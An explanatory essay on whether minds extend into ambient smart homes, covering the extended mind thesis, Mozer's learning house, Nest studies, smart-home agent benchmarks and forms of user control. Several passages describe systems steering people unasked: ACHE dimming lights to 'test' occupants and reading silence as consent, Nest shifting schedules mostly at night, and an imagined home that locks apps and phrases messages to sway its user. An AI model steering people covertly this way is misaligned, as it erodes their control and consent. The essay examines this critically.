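# Do minds extend into ambient smart environments? Cognition, control and responsibility in homes and classrooms that act on their own

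## What are ambient smart environments, and what is the extended mind thesis?

An ambient smart environment is a place, such as a home or a classroom, whose networked devices sense the people in it, learn about them and act in the background without explicit commands. Engineers and electronics companies developed the idea from the late 1980s onwards. The extended mind thesis is the claim in the philosophy of mind that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind, and not only aids to it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, using a paper notebook as their main example. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas, arguing that a home which senses its user and adapts to them can form a single cognitive system with that person. The 2025 paper revises the 1998 one as well as applying it.

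### From invisible computers to rooms that learn

Mark Weiser, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, complained in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that the personal computer demanded too much attention. He wanted to replace it with hundreds of small networked machines in every room, which people would use without noticing them, an approach he had named "ubiquitous computing" in 1988. His models were writing and the electric motor. People take in a street sign without deciding to read it, and drivers have no reason to think about the 22 motors and 25 solenoids that Weiser counted in the manual of an ordinary car.

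In the modest prototypes, staff wore badges that identified them to receivers around the building, so that doors opened only for the right wearer and phone calls followed people from room to room. Weiser stressed that none of this needed artificial intelligence, since a computer can adapt a good deal based only on which room it is in. In the article's best-known scene, a woman named Sal is about to wake. Her alarm clock detects her restless rolling and asks, "Coffee?", and she mumbles yes. The clock recognises only "yes" and "no", but it does ask her, and many later versions of the idea leave out that question.

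"Ambient intelligence" added learning. The electronics company Philips developed the idea in internal workshops in 1998, facilitated by the Californian consultancy Palo Alto Ventures, and presented it publicly in 1999. (Accounts of its origin differ, and Quesada-García, Valero-Flores and Lozano-Gómez (2023), in *Active and Assisted Living, a Practice for the Ageing Population*, credit Eli Zelkha, Brian Epstein and their team at the consultancy.) Aarts and Encarnação (2006), in *Into Ambient Intelligence*, acknowledge the debt to Weiser and list five features of the new vision: electronics are spread throughout the surroundings, and the system identifies the person, place and situation, adjusts its services to that person, adapts by learning, and anticipates by reasoning. Weiser's badges already covered most of the first three. Learning and anticipation are the main additions, and they make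 it possible for the surroundings to act on people's behalf, which Aarts and Encarnação mention almost in passing.

The European Commission took up the vision for its research funding, and an advisory group had 35 experts help write scenarios of life in 2010. In the resulting report, *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001) describe a business traveller, Maria, whose rented car opens as she walks up to it and whose hotel room adopts her preferences as she enters. A learning centre consults its members' diaries and asks some of them to come in at the same time. An office worker, Dimitrios, wears a device that answers his calls in an imitation of his voice and works out whether his wife's call is urgent enough to disturb him. He gave it some initial instructions and meant to update them now and then, but never did. Ducatel and colleagues insist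 that ordinary people must be able to control such systems and that "the 'off-switch' should be within reach".

Progress was slower than the scenarios suggested. Punie (2003), in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, noted that most of the technologies needed were not yet on the market. The European Union funded 155 projects on assisted living for older people between 2008 and 2013, and Quesada-García and colleagues counted only 19 that brought anything to market. White and colleagues still write largely in the future tense. What today's commercial products do without being asked is a separate empirical question.

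### Acting first and knowing first

White and colleagues' definition keeps Weiser's invisibility and the learning that characterizes ambient intelligence, and adds the condition that the user gives no deliberate input. There is no screen to consult or button to press, and the system works whether or not anyone is thinking about it.

White and colleagues then distinguish two ways a system can get ahead of its user. The first is to act before the user does. Their example is the key fob that unlocks a car as the owner approaches. They call it low-tech, though in 2001 Maria's car was still part of a vision of the future. The fob saves the owner a hand movement but provides no new information, because the owner already knows that they are walking towards the car and want to get in.

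A system's data can also support a conclusion that the user has not drawn and perhaps could not draw. White and colleagues imagine a bathroom that tracks gum health through the toothbrush, weight through scales in the floor and early signs of eye disease through the mirror. Combined with records of sleep, movement and work, such data might point to the cause of a recurring complaint, which neither the user nor a doctor would have picked out from so many possibilities.

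A heating timer acts before its user does but produces no new information, while a sleep tracker that only draws a graph may produce new information but does not act on it. The hard cases are systems that do both, because they act on information the user does not have. An owner whose car unlocks at the wrong moment sees the mistake at once, but someone whose home has rearranged the afternoon because of a forecast about their blood sugar has no comparable way to check for one.

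### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about a third of that, including the time to select the button. Experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had shown that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to place it once they have decided. Clark and Chalmers add an invented third case, a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button differs from the implant only in being outside the player's head.

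From this they draw a general test, later known as the parity principle. When a person deals with a task, a part of the world outside their head may do some of the work. Under this test, that part of the world is part of the person's thinking if people would, without hesitation, recognise the same work as part of the thinking had it happened in the person's head.

The principle demands less than readers often assume. White and colleagues stress that the outside process need not resemble anything neural. Ink on paper can pass the test even though it works nothing like a synapse, because the comparison concerns what the whole arrangement allows a person to achieve. The principle also does not make everything useful a part of the mind. People applying it must ignore location and judge whether they would call a process thinking if it happened inside the head, and they may well disagree. It does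 not imply that consciousness extends into the room either, since Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone.

The notebook example is meant to show that beliefs can extend, as well as processes. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, just as people believe many things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was there before he looked it up, and that his belief was in the notebook.

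Their main argument is that Otto's walk should be explained in the same way as Inga's. Inga went to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was there. Saying that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, then read it and formed a belief about the museum, adds a step to the explanation. Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so the same step would have to be added to the explanation of nearly everything he does, and nobody explains Inga's behaviour by her beliefs about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook has 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and if the two men differ in what they believe, the difference cannot be in their heads.

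The obvious objections do not weaken the thesis much. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto showers without the notebook, but Inga also keeps her beliefs while asleep or drunk. Otto has to look at a page whereas Inga simply recalls, but it is not clear why how retrieval feels should decide whether someone believes something. A guidebook consulted once would not qualify, because Clark and Chalmers set conditions on how constantly a person uses such an aid and how readily they trust it. An opponent can still reply that this is not what "belief" means. Clark and Chalmers decline to argue about usage and say that the word *ought* to cover Otto, because it then picks out something more unified and explains more. The thesis is therefore partly a proposal about how to classify minds, and its appeal depends on how much the new classification explains.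 Clark and Chalmers were not equally convinced of it themselves, and a footnote lists them in order of their degree of belief.

### Parts and causes

Someone who holds the embedded view can accept all of Otto's story except its conclusion, because on that view outside things support or shape thinking but are not parts of it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, embedded and extended views agree that cognition depends strongly on the environment but disagree about the kind of dependence. An embedded approach allows the environment "only a causal influence", as *What Is Embodied Cognition (EC)?* puts it, whereas the extended mind thesis is about what thinking is made of. Michael Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, describes it as the thesis that some of the physical machinery of mind lies beyond the skull and skin.

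Philosophers call the stronger relation constitution, which means being part of a process rather than causing or influencing it. White and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fire alarm. The alarm causes an evacuation but isn't part of it, because the evacuation consists of people walking down the stairs and out of the door. On the embedded view, Otto's notebook is like the alarm because it prompts his thinking. For Clark and Chalmers, the notebook is more like the walking because it is part of his thinking.

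The alarm also shows why the dispute is hard to settle by experiment. Clark and Chalmers point out that a person copes worse without the outside component, just as they would after losing part of the brain. That is true, but an evacuation also fails without its alarm. Losing an ability when something is removed shows that the thing mattered, but not whether it was part of the process or only a cause of it. The case for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind therefore has to rest on the role the notebook plays. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have long accused defenders of the thesis of inferring that something is part of cognition from the fact that it affects cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* reports that critics make the same charge against claims about the body's role in thinking. White and colleagues answer that parts and causes are harder to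 separate in a process that unfolds over time than in the case of a statue and its sculptor.

### Utto's home

White and colleagues apply the thesis to the smart home through a story about an imaginary man named Utto. He works from home and finds life stressful, and his anxiety has begun to affect his sleep and diet. Wearable devices and sensors around the home collect data on his body, his behaviour and the rooms. The system uses this data to gradually build a model of what leads to what in his life, including patterns he could never track himself.

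The system learns when Utto struggles most with stress and when he tends to procrastinate, and it predicts dips in his energy from his blood glucose. It reorders his tasks and adjusts their complexity accordingly. While he is concentrating, it slows the arrival of email and may block non-urgent contact. It pays bills and budgets for healthy groceries, tasks he neglects under stress. It discourages frivolous online spending by locking apps, hiding them far from the home screen, slowing the scrolling or making the device vibrate strongly. It changes the colour and brightness of the light to alter his mood, and when the stress is severe it pulses the light in rhythms meant to synchronise his brain activity. A language model phrases the system's messages with figures of speech meant to influence how he thinks and feels. White and colleagues add that such a system could sometimes make life harder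 on purpose, to disrupt habits such as the social withdrawal that can entrench depression.

They cite research for a number of these techniques and mark others as speculative, but the paper reports no trial of the whole. Whether such a place would do its user any good is an open question, and a preprint has taken it as its title: *Are ambient smart environments sufficient for developing good habits?*

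The parity principle gives different results for different functions of Utto's home, so a verdict on one need not apply to the others. If Utto weighed up his tasks in his head and left the difficult one until after lunch, anyone would call that thinking, so the home's reordering of his tasks has a fair claim to count as part of his thinking. The lighting has a weaker claim, because his pupils also adjust to brightness, and hardly anyone calls that thinking even though it happens inside the head. Bill-paying is different again, because it mostly consists of doing something in the world.

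Utto seems to live alone in the story, but most homes and all classrooms have other occupants, such as guests, children, carers or pupils, who never set the system up and whose habits it may learn anyway. The story also doesn't mention a vendor, the company that supplies such a system and can usually change it remotely.

### One lost email

Suppose that Utto's home classes a message as non-urgent and holds it back, and the client who sent it goes elsewhere. One question is whether Utto's cognition extends into the home, so that sorting the message was part of his thinking rather than a service to it. Another is whether his agency extends too. Agency is the capacity to act for reasons or goals, rather than merely to cause effects, so this second question is about whether Utto ignored the client or something simply happened to his inbox. A further question is who controls the system and who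 is responsible for it. The threshold for "urgent" might come from Utto, from the vendor's default settings or from a pattern in old data that nobody has looked at.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. When a bank carries out a standing order, the customer has paid the rent, though nobody thinks the bank's computers are part of the customer's mind. Conversely, Clark and Chalmers allow that some of a person's beliefs might be embodied in a secretary, but if the secretary throws away a letter, the secretary is still the one who threw it away. Whether the employer must answer for it depends on instructions, supervision and the law, and the location of the employer's beliefs doesn't settle any of these.

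The answers can still affect one another. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person". To interfere with Otto in this way, someone would have to get hold of his notebook and tear out pages. A vendor could do something comparable to Utto with a software update while he sleeps.

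## What do smart homes do unasked, and how far can people steer them?

Before a home can hold back an email to Utto, its software has to go through a cycle. Sensors record movement, temperature, sound or the use of a device. From these readings the software infers who is present and what they are doing, and predicts what they will do or want next. It then chooses an action, which may be to do nothing, and uses people's responses to adjust its next predictions.

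Learning thermostats are the most familiar products that run the whole cycle. According to Google, which sells the Nest thermostat, people set whatever temperature they like for the first few days, and the device turns those choices into a weekly schedule. It learns how fast the house warms up and takes the weather into account, so it can start heating early enough to reach the target on time. When everyone goes out, it switches to an energy-saving temperature.

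A smart thermostat can mistake an occupied home for an empty one. The first Nest, as Yang and Newman describe it in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), had a motion sensor in its wall unit and treated the home as empty after about two hours without movement nearby. The sensor gives the same reading whether someone is working in an upstairs bedroom or has left for the office, so the heating can go down while they are still at home.

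Some things a smart home does without a command involve no choice by the system. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) does not count a timer going off as a proactive decision, because the user's rule has already fixed when that happens. A proactive agent compares intervening with staying silent, then stays silent, asks, assists or acts. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Smart technologies*, draws a similar distinction between thermostats. An ordinary one senses the temperature and switches on the heating, but only a smart one adapts its behaviour to how people have set it.

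It is useful to count withholding information as one of the home's choices, because people rarely notice it. Utto can see that the lights have changed, but if the home withholds an email, he doesn't know there is anything to correct.

### A house that learned from complaints

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, had the whole cycle running in his own home. In *The Neural Network House*, he argues that most people found programming a video recorder too daunting, so they would never program an entire house, and that hiring a technician every time the family's habits changed was expensive. The house would therefore have to program itself by observing the people in it.

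The building was a three-room schoolhouse from 1905 near Boulder, and its renovation in 1992 added nearly five miles of wire for sensors. Sensors in each room detected light, temperature, sound, motion and whether doors and windows were open. Mozer's system, ACHE (adaptive control of home environments), could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, the water heater, the furnace and two electric heaters. Because there were motion sensors throughout the house, ACHE could treat a room as occupied until motion appeared in a neighbouring room that had been empty, so a person could sit still and read for an hour without the lights going out.

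Neural networks then predicted things such as how much hot water the household would use or whether someone would enter a room in the next few seconds. One component used these predictions to set a target, such as a brightness or temperature, and another worked out which devices to use to reach it. Mozer separated the two components because only the choice of target depends on what people like. If the occupants or their tastes changed, the system would have to relearn only how to set targets.

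With comfort as its only aim, ACHE could have kept the house at 70°F all day, and with energy saving as its only aim it could have turned everything off. Mozer wanted both, so he gave the system a single cost to minimise:

$$J(t_0) = E\left[\lim_{\kappa \to \infty} \frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+\kappa} \big(d(x_t) + e(u_t)\big)\right]$$

Here d(xₜ) is the cost of discomfort when the house is in state xₜ at time t, e(uₜ) is the cost of the energy that decision uₜ uses, and E is the expected value. J is therefore the expected long-run average cost per time step. The system searches for a policy (a rule that assigns a decision to every state of the house) that minimizes J.

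Energy use and discomfort can only be added together if they are measured in the same unit. Mozer chose dollars. Electricity and gas already have prices, but an hour in a chilly room does not, so he needed what he called a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor". He tried two ways of setting it. One estimated how much productivity people lost when the system ignored their wishes. The other adjusted the factor over several months according to how much they were willing to pay for energy.

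ACHE inferred discomfort from people's corrections, since it had no direct measure. When someone turned up a thermostat or switched on a lamp, the system counted its own choice as a failure and added a discomfort cost to it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lighting the hallway for one visit uses half a cent of electricity and that the system counts the discomfort of a correction as 10 cents. Turning the light on always costs half a cent. Leaving it off costs nothing if the person doesn't mind, but 10.5 cents if they reach for the switch, because they then use the electricity as well. On a dim evening with a 30% chance of a correction, leaving the light off has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10.5 = 3.15 cents, so the system turns it on. On a bright afternoon with a 2% chance, the expected cost is 0.21 cents, so the light stays off. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance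 of a correction is 1 in 21.

Suppose someone now lowers the price of a correction from 10 cents to one. The system then turns on the light only when the chance that it will be needed is above one in three, so the hallway stays dark on the dim evening as well. The person's habits and the system's predictions are the same as before. The only change is to the conversion factor, which the person in the hallway cannot see.

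The real lighting controller needed only three or four visits to a room to learn the lowest brightness that people would accept. On somebody's first visit it left the light off, because its initial assumption was that people had no preference. If the person switched the light on, the controller used the lowest brightness next time and went up a step after each further correction. ACHE also sometimes set the light dimmer than the level it had learned, which Mozer describes as "testing" the inhabitant. If nobody objected, the dimmer setting eventually became the preferred one.

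That last step assumes that people who don't complain are comfortable, which is doubtful. They may have their hands full, be about to leave the room, or have given up. The formula counts discomfort only when it makes someone touch a switch, so it can't distinguish a household that has given up from one that is content. Every later system that learns from corrections has the same problem, even if its predictions are much better.

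The evidence that ACHE worked was encouraging but limited. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier (1997) found in *The Neurothermostat* that the heating controller had lower total costs than three alternative policies, even when they varied the price of discomfort and the regularity of people's comings and goings. These were simulations, though they used real records of who was at home and real outdoor temperatures. Mozer tested the lighting controller in the house itself, but this was a single house whose owner had designed the system. Yang and Newman report that an important conclusion of the project was that adaptive homes should "educate" their occupants about how they work, so that people can respond sensibly when something fails.

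### What homes do now

Thermostats that learn a heating schedule have been on sale since 2011, when Nest introduced one. Nest says the schedule starts empty and keeps adapting to the household. It reports savings of 16.2% on heating and 19.8% on cooling in peak seasons, compared with a thermostat held at one constant temperature, set at the 90th percentile of what the household chooses. A family that already turned the heating down at night would presumably save less.

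The more ambitious kind of learning that Mozer tried was reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes it as largely undemonstrated in real houses. The experiment compared a reinforcement learning controller with one that plans ahead from a model of the building, running each for one month in a single occupied house in Indiana.

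Language models have changed how people give instructions to smart homes more than how the homes control heating. In 2025 Amazon began rolling out Alexa+, a version of its assistant that uses language models, and Google began replacing its older assistant on home speakers with Gemini. These assistants can respond to a remark like "It feels sticky" by turning on the dehumidifier, whereas older ones needed an explicit command. Researchers are also trying to make people's preferences carry over to homes with different devices. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) presents IoTGPT, a system meant to transfer preferences from an air conditioner to a fan, for example. The 15 people who tried it were all between 24 and 32 years old, so the study provides little evidence about families or older people.

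Benchmarks give a better idea of how reliable these agents are. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which temperature, humidity, light and air quality change gradually as devices run. It tests 18 agents on 600 episodes, half of which contain an impossible request, such as one for a device that isn't there. The agents controlled devices reliably when told exactly what to do. Scheduling, such as making a dishwasher and a washing machine finish at the same time, was the hardest category. GPT-5.1 did much better at scheduling than the other models but took three to five times as long to respond, which Seo and colleagues consider impractical in a home.

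*SMH-Bench* (2026), which comes partly from the Chinese appliance maker Midea, is larger, with 1,100 tasks in simulated homes that have up to 135 devices. An agent fails a control task if it changes any device unrelated to the task. The benchmark tested thirteen models, and the table gives the success rates, in percent, of four of them when they could inspect the home step by step.

| Kind of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-4B |
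|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single clear command | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 69.3 |
| Commands involving several devices or conditions | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 45.6 |
| Vague requests and complaints | 92.0 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 72.0 |
| Standing rules for later | 64.0 | 68.7 | 49.3 | 21.3 |
| Conversations with several turns | 88.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 65.0 |
| Remembered preferences | 86.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 |
| Questions about the state of the home | 88.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 |
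| All tasks | 85.2 | 84.1 | 79.6 | 56.5 |

Newer models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do today. Standing rules, such as turning on the staircase light whenever there is motion in certain rooms, had the lowest scores for all four models, and none of the 13 got more than 70.7% of them right in either of the two test settings. These tasks matter most in an ambient smart environment because a standing rule acts later, when nobody is thinking about it. People notice immediately if they ask for a lamp and the wrong one turns on, but they may not notice a faulty rule for weeks. In *SimuHome*, an agent also gets no error message when a scheduled command fails, because the simulator copies how real platforms can change between planning an action and executing it.

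The table includes Qwen3.5-4B because it is small enough to run on modest hardware inside a home. A household that used it could keep its data at home and would not depend on a vendor's servers, but at these scores the model would make many more mistakes.

Every task in both home benchmarks begins with something a person says, so the benchmarks measure how well agents follow instructions, not how well they judge when to act unasked. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) tests that judgment on phones. In 64 of its tasks, the agent receives only the time, the place and the state of the phone, and must act, propose an action or stay silent. Ordering coffee when someone arrives at the office in the morning may be right for one person and unwelcome for another. The same problem arises in homes, with the added difficulty that several people may be in the room.

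Research on monitoring older people is active, but much of it stops at measurement. *AI-Based Measurement Tools for Intrinsic Capacity in Older Adults* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of systems that use AI to assess abilities such as memory, walking, sight and hearing in clinics, community settings and homes. About 71% of the studies dated from 2021 or later. Gait, speech, facial features and performance on digital tasks were among the most common signals. Seventy studies dealt with cognition alone, and only nine covered several kinds of ability together. Yu and colleagues think such tools could complement ordinary assessments but still need thorough validation. Deciding how to respond to a detected change, such as a change in someone's walk, is a separate problem.

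### How much of Utto's home exists?

Many of Utto's services are available separately. Banks pay bills automatically, phones filter notifications and lock distracting apps, bulbs change colour, and wearable sensors track sleep and blood glucose. Language models can phrase a message in almost any style. But the user usually sets the rule, so by the definition in *Proactive Service Agents* these services are closer to timers than to systems that make decisions. Heating systems that learn are the main exception among the products above.

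No system described above joins these services as White and colleagues imagine, with one model of Utto's life guiding them all. The nine studies of several abilities in the review by Yu and colleagues are a modest step towards the measuring part of that vision. Pulsing light for severe stress is still only imagined as a household service, even if laboratories can achieve something with flickering light. The deliberate difficulties meant to break bad habits are also still imagined.

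Better models may close some of this gap quickly, but even a capable model needs feedback to learn from, and some services provide little of it. Mozer's lighting controller received feedback within seconds, because people who disliked the dark reached for the switch. Utto has no equivalent switch when his home moves a difficult task to the afternoon, and if his stress falls a week later, there could be many reasons. The learning step of the cycle therefore works best for heating and lighting and is weakest for the services that make Utto's home interesting.

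### Four kinds of control

People can steer a smart home by overriding an action, understanding why it happened, changing the system's goal, or leaving the system altogether. A home can offer any one of these without the others. For example, a light switch lets people override the system but doesn't explain what it did, and a notification may explain a decision that nobody can reverse. Vendors who promise "control" often mean the ability to override, which is the easiest of the four to provide.

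### Overriding a system that learns

In 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households with a Nest thermostat, and ten of them also kept diaries for three weeks. Most were happy with it overall. One woman used to wear a sweatshirt indoors in summer because her old thermostat confused her, but with the Nest she changed the temperature instead. The thermostat's learning was less popular than its design and phone app.

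One man was satisfied with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he called it "too controlling" and was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to visit and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest recorded the lower temperature as a new routine. Adjusting a learning thermostat, unlike an ordinary one, also affects its future settings, and this man had no easy way to change only the current temperature. Yang and Newman propose letting people flag a change as an exception.

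In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies on home heating, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) find that the same override can mean that the prediction was wrong, that someone wanted to decide for themselves, that the household had reached a compromise, that a vulnerable person needed warmth, or that the schedule cost too much. A system that treats all five as temperature preferences will learn something false from most of them. The range of meanings is also a good reason not to assume that a home with fewer overrides suits people better.

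A lack of overrides is also hard to interpret. Korus-Du and colleagues report that the effort of living with automated heating may lead people to avoid information about it and stop monitoring it. In a follow-up study, *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) compared Nest owners with people who had conventional thermostats. They found that the Nest only temporarily changed how people controlled their heating and cooling. If people correct a new system eagerly and then lose interest, what it learns about them comes largely from the first weeks. Low energy use can mislead too, since it may mean either that the heating is efficient or that someone is sitting in the cold because they can't afford more.

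*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a device that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One asked for confirmation before recording a dose, one recorded it automatically but offered an undo button, and one did everything automatically with no routine way to undo it. Participants tried them in a laboratory with placebos or empty containers. Of the 32 who completed all three versions, 17 preferred the undo version, 12 preferred confirmation and three preferred full automation. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 4.31 with undo, 4.06 with confirmation and 3.22 with full automation.

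The participants found the fully automatic version the least intrusive, yet they were willing to accept more interruptions in return for a chance to correct the record. Their low ratings of its autonomy and control are weaker evidence, because that scale included statements such as "I can undo or override system actions easily", on which a version without an undo button was bound to score badly. The study also kept recognition accuracy constant and lasted a single session, so it measured how people felt about lacking an undo button but could not show how many errors they would miss after a year without one.

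In interviews with 11 older people, several favoured full automation because of poor memory, weak eyesight, shaking hands or trouble with small buttons. They saw each request for confirmation as another chore to remember and another button to press. An override that requires good eyesight and a steady hand gives the least control to the people for whom designers often intend such systems. Letting them undo actions by voice or through a trusted carer might help them more than another on-screen prompt, though You and Zhou's comparison included neither.

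### Understanding why it acted

The Nest owners in Yang and Newman's study had trouble working out what the device was learning about them and how it used that information. Many had bought it to save energy but ended up unsure whether it did. Most were technically skilled and interested in new devices, and several wrote software for a living, so the average household probably would not have understood it better.

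Korus-Du and colleagues explain that heating is particularly hard to learn from. Changing the thermostat setting alters energy use immediately, but the room's temperature may take an hour or more to respond, and by then the weather or the number of people in the room may have changed. Residents have to work out cause and effect from bills, displays and memory. When a smart thermostat also starts heating in advance, the radiator may come on because of something expected later, such as someone's return from work.

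An explanation can help occupants understand a single surprise, but it helps less when the home is working as intended. People learn how most machines work through an interface, which an ambient smart environment lacks by design. The more smoothly the home runs, the fewer chances its occupants have to learn how it works, and the less prepared they are when it makes a mistake. Mozer's advice about educating occupants therefore conflicts with the aim of keeping the home in the background. A home could partly reconcile the two by giving explanations only when it does something new or departs from a routine, though this would make it somewhat more noticeable.

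Understanding why a smart home did something is also of limited use on its own. Someone may know that the heating went down because the motion sensor didn't detect them, and still have to get up and wave at the sensor every two hours.

### Changing the goal

In Mozer's house, a formula defined the system's goal, and the most important number in it was the price of discomfort. Mozer could change that number because he had built the system. A user who only turns lamps on and off affects the system's estimate of what they will tolerate, but not how heavily it weighs their discomfort against the electricity bill.

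Nest describes how Seasonal Savings, a programme for its commercial thermostats, gradually adjusted people's temperature schedules over two to three weeks to use less energy. Night-time temperatures changed first, starting on the first day, and changed the most. Smaller changes for the hours when people were up and about came later. If users changed the temperature themselves, the programme sometimes slowed down or stopped, and Nest stresses that they were completely free to alter their schedules.

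Many households would welcome the goal of saving energy, and this programme took their corrections into account. But Nest chose the direction of the changes, and users could only slow them, stop them or put up with them. People are also least likely to notice small changes made slowly and mostly at night. As with ACHE's tests, a system that treats a lack of correction as acceptance will often count people as accepting changes they haven't noticed. Whether that is manipulation or considerate design depends on what the household knew and agreed to, which the temperature record doesn't show.

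Hildebrandt calls smart technologies "digital technologies of control" and thinks the most important question is whose control they serve. A smart thermostat that adapts to its profile of a household may serve the household or a company that profits from the data. Their interests can overlap for years, so the household may have no reason to ask which of them the thermostat serves.

Control over the goal is uneven within the household too. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese parents and children, distinguishes "pilot" users, who install the devices and decide on settings and routines, from "passenger" users, who live with the results and know less about the controls. Korus-Du and colleagues point out that technical standards define comfortable temperatures but not whose comfort comes first, and that smart controls can favour whoever holds the account. Much of what is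 known about steering a smart home also comes from the people who control it. In Yang and Newman's study, 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostat were men, and in 15 households nobody else gave an interview.

A passenger's obvious remedy is to talk to the pilot, and families do negotiate. *The everyday enactment of interfaces* (van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2023) describes life in smart homes as full of conflicts between what residents find appropriate and what the technology does. If a thermostat learns its schedule, two people who disagree about the temperature can now also wonder whether the other person or the machine set it.

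### Leaving, and losing the system

People can turn off a device's automation without giving up the device. Nest owners could switch off the automatic schedule and use the device as an ordinary programmable thermostat while keeping the app and the attractive dial. One household in Yang and Newman's study gave up the device altogether. Kim, Cho and Jun (2020), in *Developing Design Solutions for Smart Homes Through User-Centered Scenarios*, report that people often refuse cameras and body sensors for monitoring older people at home, even when they expect them to be useful, and that users abandon such devices at a high rate.

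In a field study and a controlled experiment reported in *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026), people who already owned smart devices were less inclined to keep using a device after seeing data practices that did not match what they had trusted it to do. The paper treats giving up the device as a last resort and recommends letting people block particular data transfers. Without that option, people who learn what a device does with their data can only accept all of it or do without the service.

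Those options are worse for some people than for others. A software developer who tires of a thermostat can buy another one for a few hundred dollars. An older person whose family agreed to let them live alone only with sensors to detect falls may have to choose between the sensors and a care home. Passengers may be able to leave only by persuading the pilot or moving out.

Vendors can also reduce people's control over a device by ending support for it. On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, including the model that Yang and Newman had studied. The thermostats kept running their schedules and people could still turn the dial on the wall, but the phone app no longer controlled them, even though their hardware had not changed. One of Yang and Newman's participants had loved being able to check the temperature from her phone and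 turn off the air conditioning while she was out.

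## Does a smart home meet the usual conditions for being part of a mind?

When a thermostat loses its phone app, its owner has to walk to the wall to change the temperature. If the extended mind thesis covers smart homes, losing the app could also be a small loss to the owner's mind. The parity principle can't decide this by itself, because people may have no firm view on whether an unfamiliar system's work would count as thinking if it happened inside the head. Philosophers have therefore proposed more specific conditions, mostly with notebooks, canes and phones in mind.

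The best-known conditions are called "trust and glue". Trust is how readily a person accepts what a thing provides, and glue is how constantly they rely on it and how easily they can access it.

### Constant availability

One objection to the extended mind is that real thinking must be portable. On this view, the mind consists only of what a person can do anywhere, without equipment. Clark and Chalmers see something in this, but they think the intuition is really about reliability. A slide rule that always hangs from an engineer's belt is as dependable as much of what is in his head. A belief also has to guide action, and information that is usually missing when it would be useful can't do that. Otto qualifies because he rarely acts on matters his notebook covers without opening it, and opening it is easy. Someone who owns a personal organiser but often answers "I don't know" without looking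 has a weaker claim to an extended mind.

Indoors, a smart home is more reliably available than the notebook, because its user can't drop it in water and doesn't have to remember to open it. But White and colleagues concede that people can't take the whole home to the office or on holiday. They suggest that smart glasses could provide a reduced version.

How much this matters depends on the service. People don't usually need their living-room heating while they are at work. It matters more when the home stores information for its user, since Otto's notebook would have been little use for getting to the museum if he could only consult it in his kitchen.

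White and colleagues describe two ways a thing can become glued to a person. It can fill a gap, as the notebook does for Otto, or it can replace an ability that then fades, as when people who rely on satellite navigation lose the ability to find their way around a city. They argue that people trust a replacement more because they adopt it for being better than their own ability. Replacement also makes it a bigger problem that the home can't travel with the person. Someone whose home has planned every working day for years may be worse at planning in a hotel room than they were before they moved into that home.

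### Endorsement

Requiring trust limits what counts as part of a person's mind. Without some such limit, anyone with a phone would count as believing everything on Google, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers noted that Otto automatically accepts what he reads in the notebook, and that each entry is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They were less sure that this past endorsement is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

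It isn't obvious how either requirement applies to a system that acts in the background. Otto reads a sentence and takes it to be true, but a home that dims the lights or holds back a message gives its user no sentence to accept. The user can only go along with what the home does, and people often go along with things because they haven't noticed them.

Past endorsement is even harder to establish when a system learns. The man whose Nest turned his pregnant daughter's visit into a routine had agreed to each lower temperature but never to the routine. Utto's home would rely on patterns that he could not have worked out himself, so he can't have endorsed them one by one. He might have endorsed the whole arrangement when he set it up, but that is much less than Otto did, and the other occupants may not have endorsed even the arrangement.

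### Trusting a home that springs surprises

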